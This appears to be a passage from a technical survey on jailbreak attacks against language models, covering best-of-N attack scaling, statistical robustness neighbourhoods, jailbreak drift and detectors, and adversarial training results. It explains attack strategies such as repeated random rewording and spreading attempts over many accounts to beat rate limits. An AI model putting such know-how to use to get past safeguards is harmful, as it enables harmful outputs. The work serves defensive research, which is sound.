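Text has no obvious counterpart to adding a little noise to every pixel, but attacks on language models can still be random. An attacker can vary the wording of a request at random, and the model's answers are usually partly random too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

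1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When p is one in 10,000, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 99% after about 46,000.

The formula needs care when a test covers many harmful requests, because p differs from one request to another. Suppose the average success rate over a set of requests is 1%. If every request has a rate of 1%, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed for about 63% of the requests. If instead one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, the attacker will succeed on 1% of the requests, however many attempts they make. A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these cases.

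Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how the rates vary and use that to predict the effect of many more attempts. They assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, here called a and b. If a request gets n attempts, the probability of k successes is then

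C(n, k) · B(k + a, n − k + b) / B(a, b),

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k attempts out of n and B is the beta function. This is the *Beta–Binomial* distribution. Feng and colleagues choose the a and b that make the observed counts most likely. A simpler method would treat k/n as the true rate for each request, but a request that withstood 100 attempts may still have a rate of one in a thousand. The Beta–Binomial method allows for this, which matters because such requests decide what happens at large N.

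Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over the Beta distribution gives the expected share of requests that withstand all N attempts. For large N it is approximately

[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · N⁻ᵃ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a power law, since each tenfold increase in N multiplies the share by the same number, 10⁻ᵃ. A small a means that many requests have rates close to zero, so the share falls slowly.

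Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4 in a simulation, which gives an average success rate of 9.1% for one attempt. The attack success rate is about 74% after 100 attempts, 89% after 1,000 and 96% after 10,000. If every request had the same 9.1% rate, the attack success rate would exceed 99.9% after 100 attempts. Variation between requests therefore slows the attacker considerably, but the number of requests for which every attempt has failed keeps falling.

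In tests on actual models, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. Their best method was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that ranking attacks by a single attempt can be misleading. Against one commercial model, an attack that was less successful than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

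The fitted values hold only for one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so a different set of requests could give a different curve. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself, arguing from tests on five open models that the rates are closer to log-normal than to Beta. If so, the exponent grows with N, and a power law fitted to few attempts would understate success after very many.

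### Tries and information

Repeated random attempts are a kind of search, because the attacker can discard the attempts that fail and keep one that succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With N = 1, this is the model's ordinary failure rate on random inputs. As N grows, it approaches 1, the worst case, for any p above zero. Random and crafted inputs therefore differ in how much searching went into them, and that search can include random attempts.

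The number of attempts is only part of this effort, because an attacker who learns from each attempt needs far fewer. An attacker who can see the score of the earlier linear classifier with 4,096 coordinates could search in two ways. An informed search measures how the score changes along m random directions and combines the results, while an uninformed search tries random perturbations of the permitted length until one works.

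| Permitted length | Directions measured in an informed search | Random tries needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 64δ | about 1 | 6 |
| 10δ | about 41 | 14 billion |
| 2δ | about 1,024 | about 10²⁵⁸ |

An informed search has little advantage over random tries when the permitted length is large, but when it is small, a modest informed search still succeeds and random tries almost never do. A developer who tests only with random noise would see no failures at 10δ, although an attacker could find one with about forty measurements.

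The calculation for language models assumes independent attempts, so an attacker who adapts to the model's answers may do better than it predicts. Attackers can also share prompts that work. Suppose a random rewording succeeds after 10,000 attempts. If the wording caused the success, anyone who copies the prompt may succeed at once. If the success was due to chance in how the model answered, the copied prompt may still work only once in 10,000 attempts. An ordinary user can also find a working prompt by accident and post it online, so that a random failure for the first user becomes a crafted input when someone else sends the same text.

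Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk, provided the limit applies to the attacker and not just to each account. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1/10,000 and each account is allowed 100 attempts, a single account has about a 1% chance of at least one success. An attacker with 100 accounts can make 10,000 attempts, which raises that chance to about 63%.

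## Whether jailbreak prompts lie near normal use in any of these senses

A person who writes a jailbreak prompt chooses every word, tries again if it fails and may share it if it works. Showing that one of the classical neighbourhoods still covers such prompts requires four claims. The prompts that a service receives must follow a fairly stable nominal distribution P. There must be a distance between prompts under which small changes leave the right response the same. A small fraction or radius must be enough to include attackers' prompts. The developer's goal must be to keep the average loss over all traffic low. An argument based on contamination needs all of these except the claim about distance.

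### Attackers who react to each patch

A service can always describe last month's prompts, but that description helps next month only if attackers keep doing roughly the same things.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. An attack method that ignores the defender's model defines a fixed distribution over inputs, so the defender can collect samples from it and train a new model that resists the method. If the method depends on the model's parameters, replacing the model changes the attacks, and the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. Several published detectors of altered images had already failed against attacks adapted to them.

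A model trained to resist one kind of attack can remain vulnerable to others. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports tests of three chatbots, including Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack on Claude failed, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that the problem was solved. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one attack of another kind succeeded.

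Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found evidence on the other side in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of new prompts instead of human labels. At a setting that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, and the unchanged one missed about 4%. The distribution of jailbreaks therefore shifted, but slowly enough for weekly retraining to keep up.

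How far this result generalizes depends on where the prompts came from. Most came from a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues simulated two kinds of user, one who picks prompts in proportion to their votes and one who picks those whose votes are rising fastest. They dated each prompt to the day it had the most net votes and ignored its earlier history. They also left out prompts written for a single harmful purpose and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Their data therefore describe reusable prompts that had already become popular, for which it is reasonable to treat P as stable from one week to the next. The data include no attackers who keep rewriting a prompt until it gets past the current detector, and for them this assumption would not be reasonable.

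### Small changes and right answers

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, contrast the usual requirement on classifiers with the one that applies to chatbots. *Label invariance* requires that a classifier f keep the correct label y of an input x under small changes:

f(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

*Output safety* requires that the model never give a harmful response. If h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, this means

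h(f(x′)) = 0 for every prompt x′.

The formula for output safety contains no original input and no radius, so Hu and colleagues treat a prompt as a trigger for a response and don't require changes to preserve the prompt's meaning.

Edit distance, the obvious choice for text, does not make the two requirements agree in practice. It counts the words that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one prompt into another. Changing "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" to "Which of these mushrooms are unsafe to eat?" takes one edit but reverses the right answer. The restaurant customer who asks for the soup recipe in the form of a story may change almost every word and still want the same recipe.

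A larger radius doesn't help. Suppose the customer turns a ten-word question into a 200-word story, which takes at least 190 insertions. With r set to 190, an opponent can turn any ten-word question into any prompt of up to 190 words, by replacing the ten words and adding the rest. The neighbourhood then contains almost everything people type into a chatbot, and the adversarial risk is close to the greatest loss on any prompt.

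A better reply is to measure distance in meaning. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as a modified version of a plain request that the model refuses. The attack succeeds if the response answers the original request. On this definition the attacker does have to preserve something, the original request, so the soup story and the plain question would be close together. But this distance is hard to compute. A program would have to recognise that the story asks for the recipe, and a chatbot that could do this reliably could also refuse the story, so a developer who could measure the distance well would already have solved most of the problem.

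Doubts about small changes are older than chatbots. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit:

- changes that nobody could notice
- changes of any size that keep the content of a given input
- any input that looks genuine to a person
- any input that carries some required content, such as an advertisement
- any input whatever

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that gave the attacker a randomly drawn input and a tight limit on how far to move it. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an unnoticeable change, and could not find a compelling one. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally must get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers are on the streamer's side and tolerate obvious cropping. A spammer composes an image from scratch rather than altering a given one. The favourite example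 in the literature was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car, but they pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier and always works.

The usual distances were also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it counts as a large change because nearly every pixel's value changes.

A jailbreak attacker resembles the boxing pirate more than the imagined vandal, because the attacker is the one who reads the chatbot's answer. The prompt doesn't have to seem natural to anyone else unless the service monitors for suspicious text. In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, this attacker can submit any input that carries the request, or any input at all.

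Small changes are still worth studying. Rando and colleagues regard robustness to them as a necessary condition for wider robustness, though not a sufficient one, and suggest that researchers could set limited problems for language models too, such as attacks confined to a prefix of fixed length. Maloyan goes further and traces the weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to small variations in the input. For a system that makes a yes-or-no decision, Maloyan proves that

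V ≤ 1 − R_class,

where V is the system's vulnerability to attack and R_class is the expected probability that its decision stays the same under small changes. If R_class is 0.95, the vulnerability is at most 0.05. But the proof covers only localised attacks, those that stay within small changes. For all others Maloyan offers a model fitted to experimental data, which is a description of past attacks and no bound on new ones.

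### How wide a divergence ball must be

Suppose we give up on distance and ask only how much more common jailbreak prompts may become. Kullback–Leibler divergence allows an exact calculation. Let prompts of some type have probability p under P, and let an opponent raise this to q. The cheapest way is to multiply the probability of every prompt of that type by q/p and that of every other prompt by (1 − q)/(1 − p), so that the proportions within each group stay the same. The divergence from P is then

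q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If a type's probability rises from one in a billion to one half, this comes to about 9.7 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Whether 9.7 nats is a small radius depends on what else the ball contains. Setting q to 1 in the formula shows that turning a type into the whole of the traffic requires a radius of −log p. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) uses this quantity to measure how rare an event is. For a one-in-a-billion type it is 20.7 nats. With 9.7 nats, an opponent can fill the traffic with any type that makes up at least one prompt in 16,000. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 asks for a limerick, the ball contains a distribution in which every prompt does.

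A defender of the framework can object that nobody expects half of all traffic to be jailbreaks, and the next table shows that this objection is fair. The table gives the radius needed for the same one-in-a-billion type to reach various shares of traffic. The last column shows the share that a quite different type, which now makes up 1% of prompts, could reach within the same ball.

| Share that the rare type reaches | Radius in nats | Share that a 1% type could reach |
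|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.013 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.15 | 10% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 53% |
| 50% | 9.7 | 100% |
| 100% | 20.7 | 100% |

Within a radius of 0.013, jailbreaks can become a million times more common while the rest of the traffic stays recognisable. A small neighbourhood can therefore include realistic traffic with attackers in it. An attacker's own stream of messages may contain only jailbreaks, so it falls outside the neighbourhood and belongs in the bottom row.

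Even within the small ball, a large cut in the ordinary failure rate reduces the worst-case rate much less. If a chatbot fails on one ordinary prompt in a million, its worst failure rate within 0.013 nats is about 0.2%. Reducing ordinary failures a thousandfold, to one in a billion, only halves that figure. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, study the reverse problem of how low the ordinary failure rate must be to keep the worst rate under a target. For a target of 1% within 9.7 nats, the formula above requires an ordinary rate of about 10⁻⁴²², which no amount of testing could establish.

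Heinlein and colleagues recommend a different limit for rare failures, under which no event may become more than M times as likely as it is under P. To keep the worst failure rate at 1%, the failure rate under P must then be 1% divided by M. This is much easier to meet when M is about 2, which was enough to cover the 25 normal distributions in one of their examples. But raising a type's share from one in a billion to one half requires an M of 500 million, which also allows anything with a share of one in 500 million to make up the whole distribution.

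These balls can also be too narrow at any radius, because they only reweight what P already contains. If P is the record of prompts a service has received, any new wording has probability zero under every distribution in the ball. The balls also don't separate attacks from rare but harmless prompts. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, explain that the worst-case probability of an event over such a ball depends only on its probability under P. A type of attack and a type of question about a rare orchid therefore have the same worst-case probability if they are equally common.

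One could avoid the zeros by letting P be a smooth model of language that gives every text some probability. The radius then depends on how specifically one describes the attack. If each word of a 200-word prompt has on average a one-in-twenty chance of following the words before it, that exact text has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁰, and a stream that consists only of that text is 599 nats from P. If one describes the same prompt only as "a story", it may belong to a type that makes up 1% of traffic, and a stream of stories is then only 4.6 nats from P. But a stream of ordinary stories is mostly harmless, and a guarantee for it does not cover someone who sends only the story that works as a jailbreak.

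A contamination neighbourhood avoids all these difficulties. With ε at 0.001, it contains every stream in which a thousandth of the prompts are jailbreaks, however strange or new they are. It is the only classical neighbourhood that can include every jailbreak while keeping its parameter small. But by the risk formula for a fixed model, a single prompt that always works is enough to produce the worst case, so the guarantee depends on the size of ε and hardly at all on the model.

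### One attacker among a million users

The contamination argument ultimately rests on the claim about average loss. Suppose a million people each send a chatbot one message a day. One of them is an attacker whose prompt gets a harmful answer 30% of the time. Each of the other messages has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish several ways to express the risk of such a day. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The *worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability among the queries. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one answer, or

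1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

| Measure | Value for one day |
|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0000003 |
| Behaviour frequency, with a threshold of 10% | 0.000001 |
| Worst-query risk | 0.30 |
| Aggregate risk | 0.30 |

The four numbers describe the same traffic, but the largest is a million times the smallest. If the attacker returns every day, the chance of at least one harmful answer within a month is above 99.99%, while the average loss stays the same as on the first day. As with the voucher and the soup recipe, which number matters depends on how much harm a single success does.

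Aggregate risk can also be high without any attacker. If each of a million queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is again above 99.99%, although no single query looks dangerous. A small test before release would probably miss this. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the largest elicitation probabilities in a big deployment from the ten largest in a small test. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method improves on measuring average loss and still treats queries as draws from a distribution, but it assumes that test and deployment have the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt.

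Operators do have good reasons to care about rates. If a service received ten million harmless prompts and 1,000 jailbreaks a day, a detector as good as Piet and colleagues' retrained one would catch 997 of the jailbreaks but also flag 10,000 harmless prompts, so only about 9% of its alarms would be right. False alarms take up the time of staff who have to review them and leave some customers' questions unanswered.

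Rando and colleagues discuss the view that layers of safeguards might be sufficient if they make failures rare. They accept that such safeguards protect users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are harder to test. They also think progress may be confined to the average case, since newer models may be harder to attack in general but most still produce harmful output under some attack. These remaining failures matter more when a single success can do more harm. *Risk Under Pressure*, a 2026 study of how much computation attacks need, counts every successful jailbreak equally. It lists this as a limitation and proposes that later work weigh the harm of the outcome against the attacker's investment. An expected loss could include such weights, but they would come from a judgement about harm, not from robust statistics.

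### Jailbreaks that are ordinary text

The case for coverage looks stronger in light of *mismatched generalisation*, one of two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 to explain why jailbreaks work. A language model learns from a vast and varied collection of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller and narrower one. The model can therefore follow requests in many forms of writing that its safety training never covered. These requests are unusual compared with the safety training data but familiar compared with the rest of the text the model learned from. On this account, a jailbreak can be normal language that one stage of training left out, which is the kind of shift between distributions that robust statistics was built to describe.

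Their experiments supported this account for the models of the time. They tried 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on Claude v1.3. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the 32 requests when they were asked plainly, and Claude gave none, but for every request at least one method worked on each model. They then tested their best three methods on 317 further requests, without writing new attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these with GPT-4 and on 99% with Claude. Some disguised requests had no effect on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not read them, but GPT-4 could and answered some. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, since every new ability adds a form of request that safety training must cover.

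Later work supports the same account. Hu and colleagues note that models trained on adversarial examples still fail on simple rewordings and translations, which are natural inputs just outside the training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that jailbreak techniques can succeed in combination even when a model resists each one alone. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the account by sorting failures according to which domains of language each stage of training covered.

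The other cause that Wei and colleagues proposed, *competing objectives*, fits the framework less well. Here, a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions and its training to refuse. The failure then comes from what the developer rewarded, and the model may have seen many similar prompts. Collecting data from a wider distribution does not determine which objective should take priority.

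Calling jailbreak prompts "ordinary text" also makes it easy to miss a change of nominal distribution. The mismatched generalisation account shows that many jailbreaks are plausible under the distribution of written language, but the earlier calculations used the distribution of prompts that one service receives. A prompt can be unremarkable as writing even if no customer of a restaurant's chatbot would send it.

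Hu and colleagues make the idea of natural jailbreaks precise. Let q be the distribution of pairs of prompts and responses in natural language, and restrict it to the pairs with a harmful response:

q̃(x, y) = q(x, y | h(y) = 1).

Hu and colleagues call a prompt *data-specific* if it has a high probability under q̃, and *model-specific* if it has a low probability under q̃ but works on a particular model. Data-specific prompts should work on many models, because developers train their models on much the same text. In one comparison, they used a second language model to write prompts that would naturally precede a given harmful response. These prompts succeeded far more often on five other models than prompts from two methods that search for weaknesses in a single model.

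The restricted distribution q̃ is far from q. If one pair in a million has a harmful response, the divergence is −log 10⁻⁶, or 13.8 nats, and a ball of that radius would again contain nearly everything. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing one distribution within the ball and drawing training prompts from an approximation to it. They can do so because they know which responses attackers want, and a neighbourhood defined only by its size doesn't use that information.

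This approach, by definition, gives little weight to model-specific prompts. Someone who can send a model thousands of queries can search for such prompts, and has no reason to prefer one that sounds natural or works on other models.

### A working prompt posted in public

Publication can move a prompt from one group to the other. Suppose an attacker finds an odd prompt that always works and keeps it private, using it once in 100 days on a service that receives ten million prompts a day. Its share of traffic is one in a billion. An operator who reads a random sample of 50,000 prompts a day has about a 2% chance of coming across it within a year.

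Then the attacker posts the prompt, and 1,000 people use it each day. Its share rises 100,000-fold, to one in 10,000. The new traffic distribution is only about 0.001 nats from the old one, so a general alarm for shifts in traffic would probably not go off. But the daily sample now has a 99% chance of including the prompt at least once. The prompt has become part of P, and the operator can retrain a detector on it.

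Suppose that takes a week and the retrained detector misses 0.3% of the copies. If each success costs the service a €10 voucher, the service loses €70,000 in the first week and about €30 a day after that. A theory of drifting distributions works well for an operator with this kind of loss. But if the prompt reveals the soup recipe, the detector arrives too late, and it would have been too late even if it had been ready the day after the attacker's first private success.

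## Training language models on shifted and on worst-case prompts

A developer can retrain a detector on jailbreaks only after someone has used them, but can train the chatbot in advance on a wider range of harmful requests or on worst-case small changes to requests already collected. The first approach treats jailbreaks as a shift in the distribution of prompts, and the second treats them as adversarial perturbations. If each method gave both kinds of robustness, the developer could choose the less expensive one.

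### Worst-case changes inside the model

A language model splits a prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Embeddings, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts, so a program with access to the model can calculate which small changes make a harmful answer more likely. *Continuous adversarial training* searches for the most damaging of these changes and trains the model to refuse despite them.

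Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, developed the method for chatbots because training on actual attack text was very expensive. Let x be a harmful request, b a harmful answer to it and s a refusal. The program adds a vector of length at most r to each token's embedding, and chooses these vectors, together called u, to make b as likely as possible. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower

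log p_θ(b | x + u) − log p_θ(s | x + u),

where p_θ(b | x + u) is the probability that the model answers the altered prompt with b. A model trained on nothing else might learn to refuse everything, so they mixed in ordinary conversations.

Finding one perturbation took 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for the text attack in an earlier training method. The protection also carried over to text. An attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrote each request succeeded on 40% of test requests against a model trained on attack text, and on 10% against one trained with continuous perturbations. A control model that received similar fine-tuning without perturbations gained no robustness.

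By the equivalence proved earlier, this training guards roughly against an infinity-Wasserstein ball around the training prompts, with distance measured between embeddings. The ball contains very little real text. Xhonneux and colleagues set r at 5 to 10% of the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of that average length are within 10% of it only if the angle between them is below about 6 degrees, so the ball around a prompt will seldom contain another prompt, and it never contains one with a different number of tokens. The protection against real jailbreaks must therefore come from what the model learned generalizing beyond the ball. In variants of one small model, the loss under continuous attack and the loss under one text attack correlated at 0.99, which is encouraging but limited to that model and that attack.

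Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They analyse a simplified network, a linear transformer, that reads N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. Training perturbs the embeddings by up to r, and the attacker later changes the last k examples themselves by up to s each. The squared error under attack is then at most of the order of

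(1 + ks²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + r⁴) + a constant,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix that produces the embeddings, meaning the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. If these stay the same, a larger r lowers the first term, so perturbing embeddings also helps against changes to the inputs. The constant does not shrink, however, so the bound can't show that the remaining error is small.

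Their tests on six open models show how much this protection can worsen a model's answers. On Mistral-7B, continuous training cut the success rate of one text attack from 74.6% to 7.4%. But on ordinary instructions, the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model fell from 91% to 16%. Fu and Wang's bound suggests keeping the singular values close together. Adding a penalty to encourage this raised the share to 29% with little loss of robustness, but on Llama-3.1-8B the same penalty lowered it from 46% to 30%.

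Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that the harmful requests used for training were mostly commands, and that the resulting models reacted to the grammar of a request. The model trained on attack text refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request began "Could you please". It also complied with a harmful request phrased politely. No choice of r would fix this, because the polite version has extra tokens and so lies outside a ball of any size around the command.

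### Approximation error and optimisation error

Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to two kinds of error. The developer wants a low adversarial risk over the whole distribution of prompts, but can only train on a finite dataset. *Approximation error* arises because the dataset represents the distribution badly, and *optimisation error* because the search fails to find the worst change to each prompt in the dataset. Continuous adversarial training reduces optimisation error but not approximation error.

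The split matches the distinction between data-specific and model-specific prompts. Searching around known prompts can prepare a model for attacks that exploit its peculiarities, but covering the prompts that would naturally precede a harmful answer requires new prompts.

Hu and colleagues wrote the prompts with a *diffusion language model*. Most language models only continue a text from left to right, but a diffusion language model learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text, so it can take a fixed answer and fill in a prompt that might have come before it. For each harmful answer in the training set, they generated 1,000 candidate prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best, for a total of 1,600 prompts. The generated prompts were much more varied than those from two other attack methods, as measured by the similarity of their embeddings.

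*Distributional adversarial training* applies the continuous method to these prompts. It minimises

E_{b, x∼g(·|b)} [ max_u ( log p_θ(b | x + u) − log p_θ(s | x + u) ) ] + λ · E_x [ KL( p_θ₀(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ) ],

where g(·|b) is the generator's distribution of prompts for the answer b. The second expectation runs over ordinary prompts. It penalises the model for answering them differently from the original model, whose parameters were θ₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

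### A bound based on total variation

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts is a sound substitute if the generator is good enough. Let R_q be the adversarial risk when prompts follow their natural distribution given a harmful answer, and R_g the same risk when the generator writes them. Suppose that the loss always lies between −M and M. Suppose also that the total variation distance between natural and generated prompts, averaged over harmful answers, is at most ε. This is the fidelity assumption. Then

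|R_q − R_g| ≤ 2Mε.

We first prove the result for one fixed harmful answer. If two distributions are a total variation distance t apart, the averages of any function with values between −M and M differ by at most 2Mt. We apply this to the worst-case loss for that answer, then average over the answers.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the same argument gives R_q ≤ R_g + ε. This has the form of the worst risk over a Lévy–Prokhorov neighbourhood, in which an opponent moves every input a little and replaces a share ε of them. Classical theory therefore applies to jailbreak training once the developer takes the generator's output as the nominal distribution. The strength of the bound depends on ε, which Hu and colleagues assume to be small but do not estimate. If ε is 0.05, natural prompts could cause at most five more failures per hundred than generated ones, but if ε is 0.9 the limit rises to 90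 more, which rules out almost nothing.

The theorem also fits the actual training imperfectly. Keeping the best 16 prompts in 1,000 keeps about 1.6% of the generator's distribution, at a total variation distance of about 0.98 from the original. So if the generator is close to natural language, the selected prompts are far from it. Yet the selection clearly helped. A model trained on the best 16 prompts for each answer withstood 78% of attacks with generated prompts, compared with 39% for one trained on the worst 16, at equal willingness to answer harmless questions. Even a single well-chosen prompt per answer gave 46%. Much of the method's success seems to come from finding prompts that work, which is different from finding prompts that resemble the natural distribution.

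A smaller mismatch concerns M. The theorem requires a cap on the loss because log-probabilities have no lower limit. Xhonneux and colleagues used thresholds, but Hu and colleagues dropped them because the model became more robust without them.

### Results on Llama3-8B

Hu and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful requests with five attacks. One attack made 1,000 random variations of each request by scrambling words and altering characters. Another used about 1,000 natural-looking prompts from the diffusion model. An attack counted as successful if any of its attempts produced a harmful answer. The table gives success rates on Llama3-8B in per cent. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions from the XSTest benchmark that the model answered.

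| Training | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any of the five attacks | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Generated prompts only | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Both | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. Continuous training stopped every random variation but barely reduced the success of generated prompts. Training on generated prompts made those prompts less successful but did little against random variations. Both models failed on 88 of the 100 requests under at least one attack. Combining the two kinds of training worked far better than using either alone. Generated prompts succeeded somewhat more often against the combination than against training on those prompts alone (32% against 23%), but a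 difference of nine requests in a hundred could be chance.

The complete protection against random variations is unsurprising, since random changes are much milder than the worst-case changes used in training. Resistance to changes near one prompt is weak evidence of resistance at prompts far from it.

On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after combined training, compared with 93% after continuous training alone. In a separate experiment on Llama3-8B, training on 16 generated prompts per harmful answer instead of one lowered the success rate of generated prompts from 54% to 22%. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies a similar lack of variety in earlier adversarial training. It varies the model's internal states without aiming at a fixed harmful answer, so that the model trains on a wider range of failures.

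The models became less helpful. Llama3-8B answered 66.0% of harmless questions before the training and 46.4% after it, so about three in ten of the answers it used to give became refusals or something similar. Continuous training alone caused the whole drop. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with continuous training and to 46.4% with both. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the models mainly became more reluctant to answer. A developer can recover some helpfulness by strengthening the penalty for departing from the original model. When helpfulness stayed near its original level, Hu and colleagues' method was about as robust as earlier methods were at their usual settings.

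### What an infinite radius means

To have one less setting to tune, Hu and colleagues set the radius r to infinity (ten million in practice) and limited the search only by its number of steps, which was 20 per prompt for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B. They did the same for the model trained with continuous training alone, so the comparison between the methods is fair.

Using an infinite radius changes what we can conclude about neighbourhoods from the results. A ball of infinite radius around a prompt contains every sequence of embeddings of the same length, including those of every other prompt with that many tokens. If the search had found the worst input in the ball, the choice of starting prompt would hardly have mattered, and generated prompts would have added little. But generated prompts lowered the strongest attack's success rate from 88% to 32%, so the search was exploring only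 a small part of the ball.

The model therefore trained on whatever region 20 steps could reach from each prompt. That region depends on the step size, the prompt and the current state of the model, and nobody has described it as a distance. The results show that local search and a better choice of starting points work well together, but they leave open whether a small radius around ordinary prompts contains the jailbreaks, which the infinite setting cannot test.

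### Reweighting the hardest prompts

A response to approximation error that takes less computation is to keep the same prompts and give more weight to the difficult ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called WARDEN. It first finds the worst change to each prompt's embeddings, as in continuous training. It then replaces the plain average of the resulting losses with the highest weighted average over all weightings whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights is at most c.

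Trying every reweighting would be impossible, but convex duality reduces the problem to a search over one number λ:

min_{λ≥0} { λc + (λ + κ) log E[exp(L/(λ + κ))] }.

Here L is the loss on a prompt after the worst change, and the average gives every training prompt equal weight. The small constant κ keeps the calculation stable by penalising extreme reweightings. The solution weights each prompt in proportion to exp(L/(λ + κ)). If two prompts have losses of 1 and 3, the one with the higher loss gets 7.4 times the weight of the other when λ + κ is 1, but only 1.2 times the weight when λ + κ is 10.

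If every loss were 0 or 1, this reweighting would favour the same model as ordinary training. WARDEN's losses are graded, so two models can have the same average loss while one does much worse on its hardest prompts. The reweighting then favours the other model.

WARDEN either learns λ gradually along with the model's parameters or solves for the best λ at every step. The table shows some results, all in percentages. Attack success is measured on 40 harmful requests and averaged over four kinds of attack, and the last column shows the share of simple harmless requests the model still answered. The preference-based method, also by Xhonneux and colleagues, is a variant of continuous training that needs no ordinary conversations.

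| Model and basic method | Treatment of λ | Attack success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, preference-based | Solved | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Zephyr-7B, preference-based | Solved | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B, continuous | Learned | 6.3 → 0 | 100 → 65 |
| Llama3-8B, continuous | Solved | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 |

The Mistral-7B result is the best evidence for WARDEN, since attack success halved and the model stayed helpful. On Zephyr-7B, much of the apparent gain may come from the model refusing about half of all prompts. The small improvement in the last row is weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues also tested a publicly released Llama3-8B with the same continuous training and no reweighting, and its attack success was only 1.3%. Two models trained with the same method therefore differed by more than WARDEN's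 gain.

The results depend on how strongly training reweights the prompts. On Mistral-7B, a fixed λ gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than with no reweighting. When λ was solved for at each step, a divergence of about 0.1 worked best and larger values did worse. In a batch of 16 prompts, a divergence of 0.1 can raise the hardest prompt's weight from 6% to about 20%. Above that, training may concentrate on a few odd cases.

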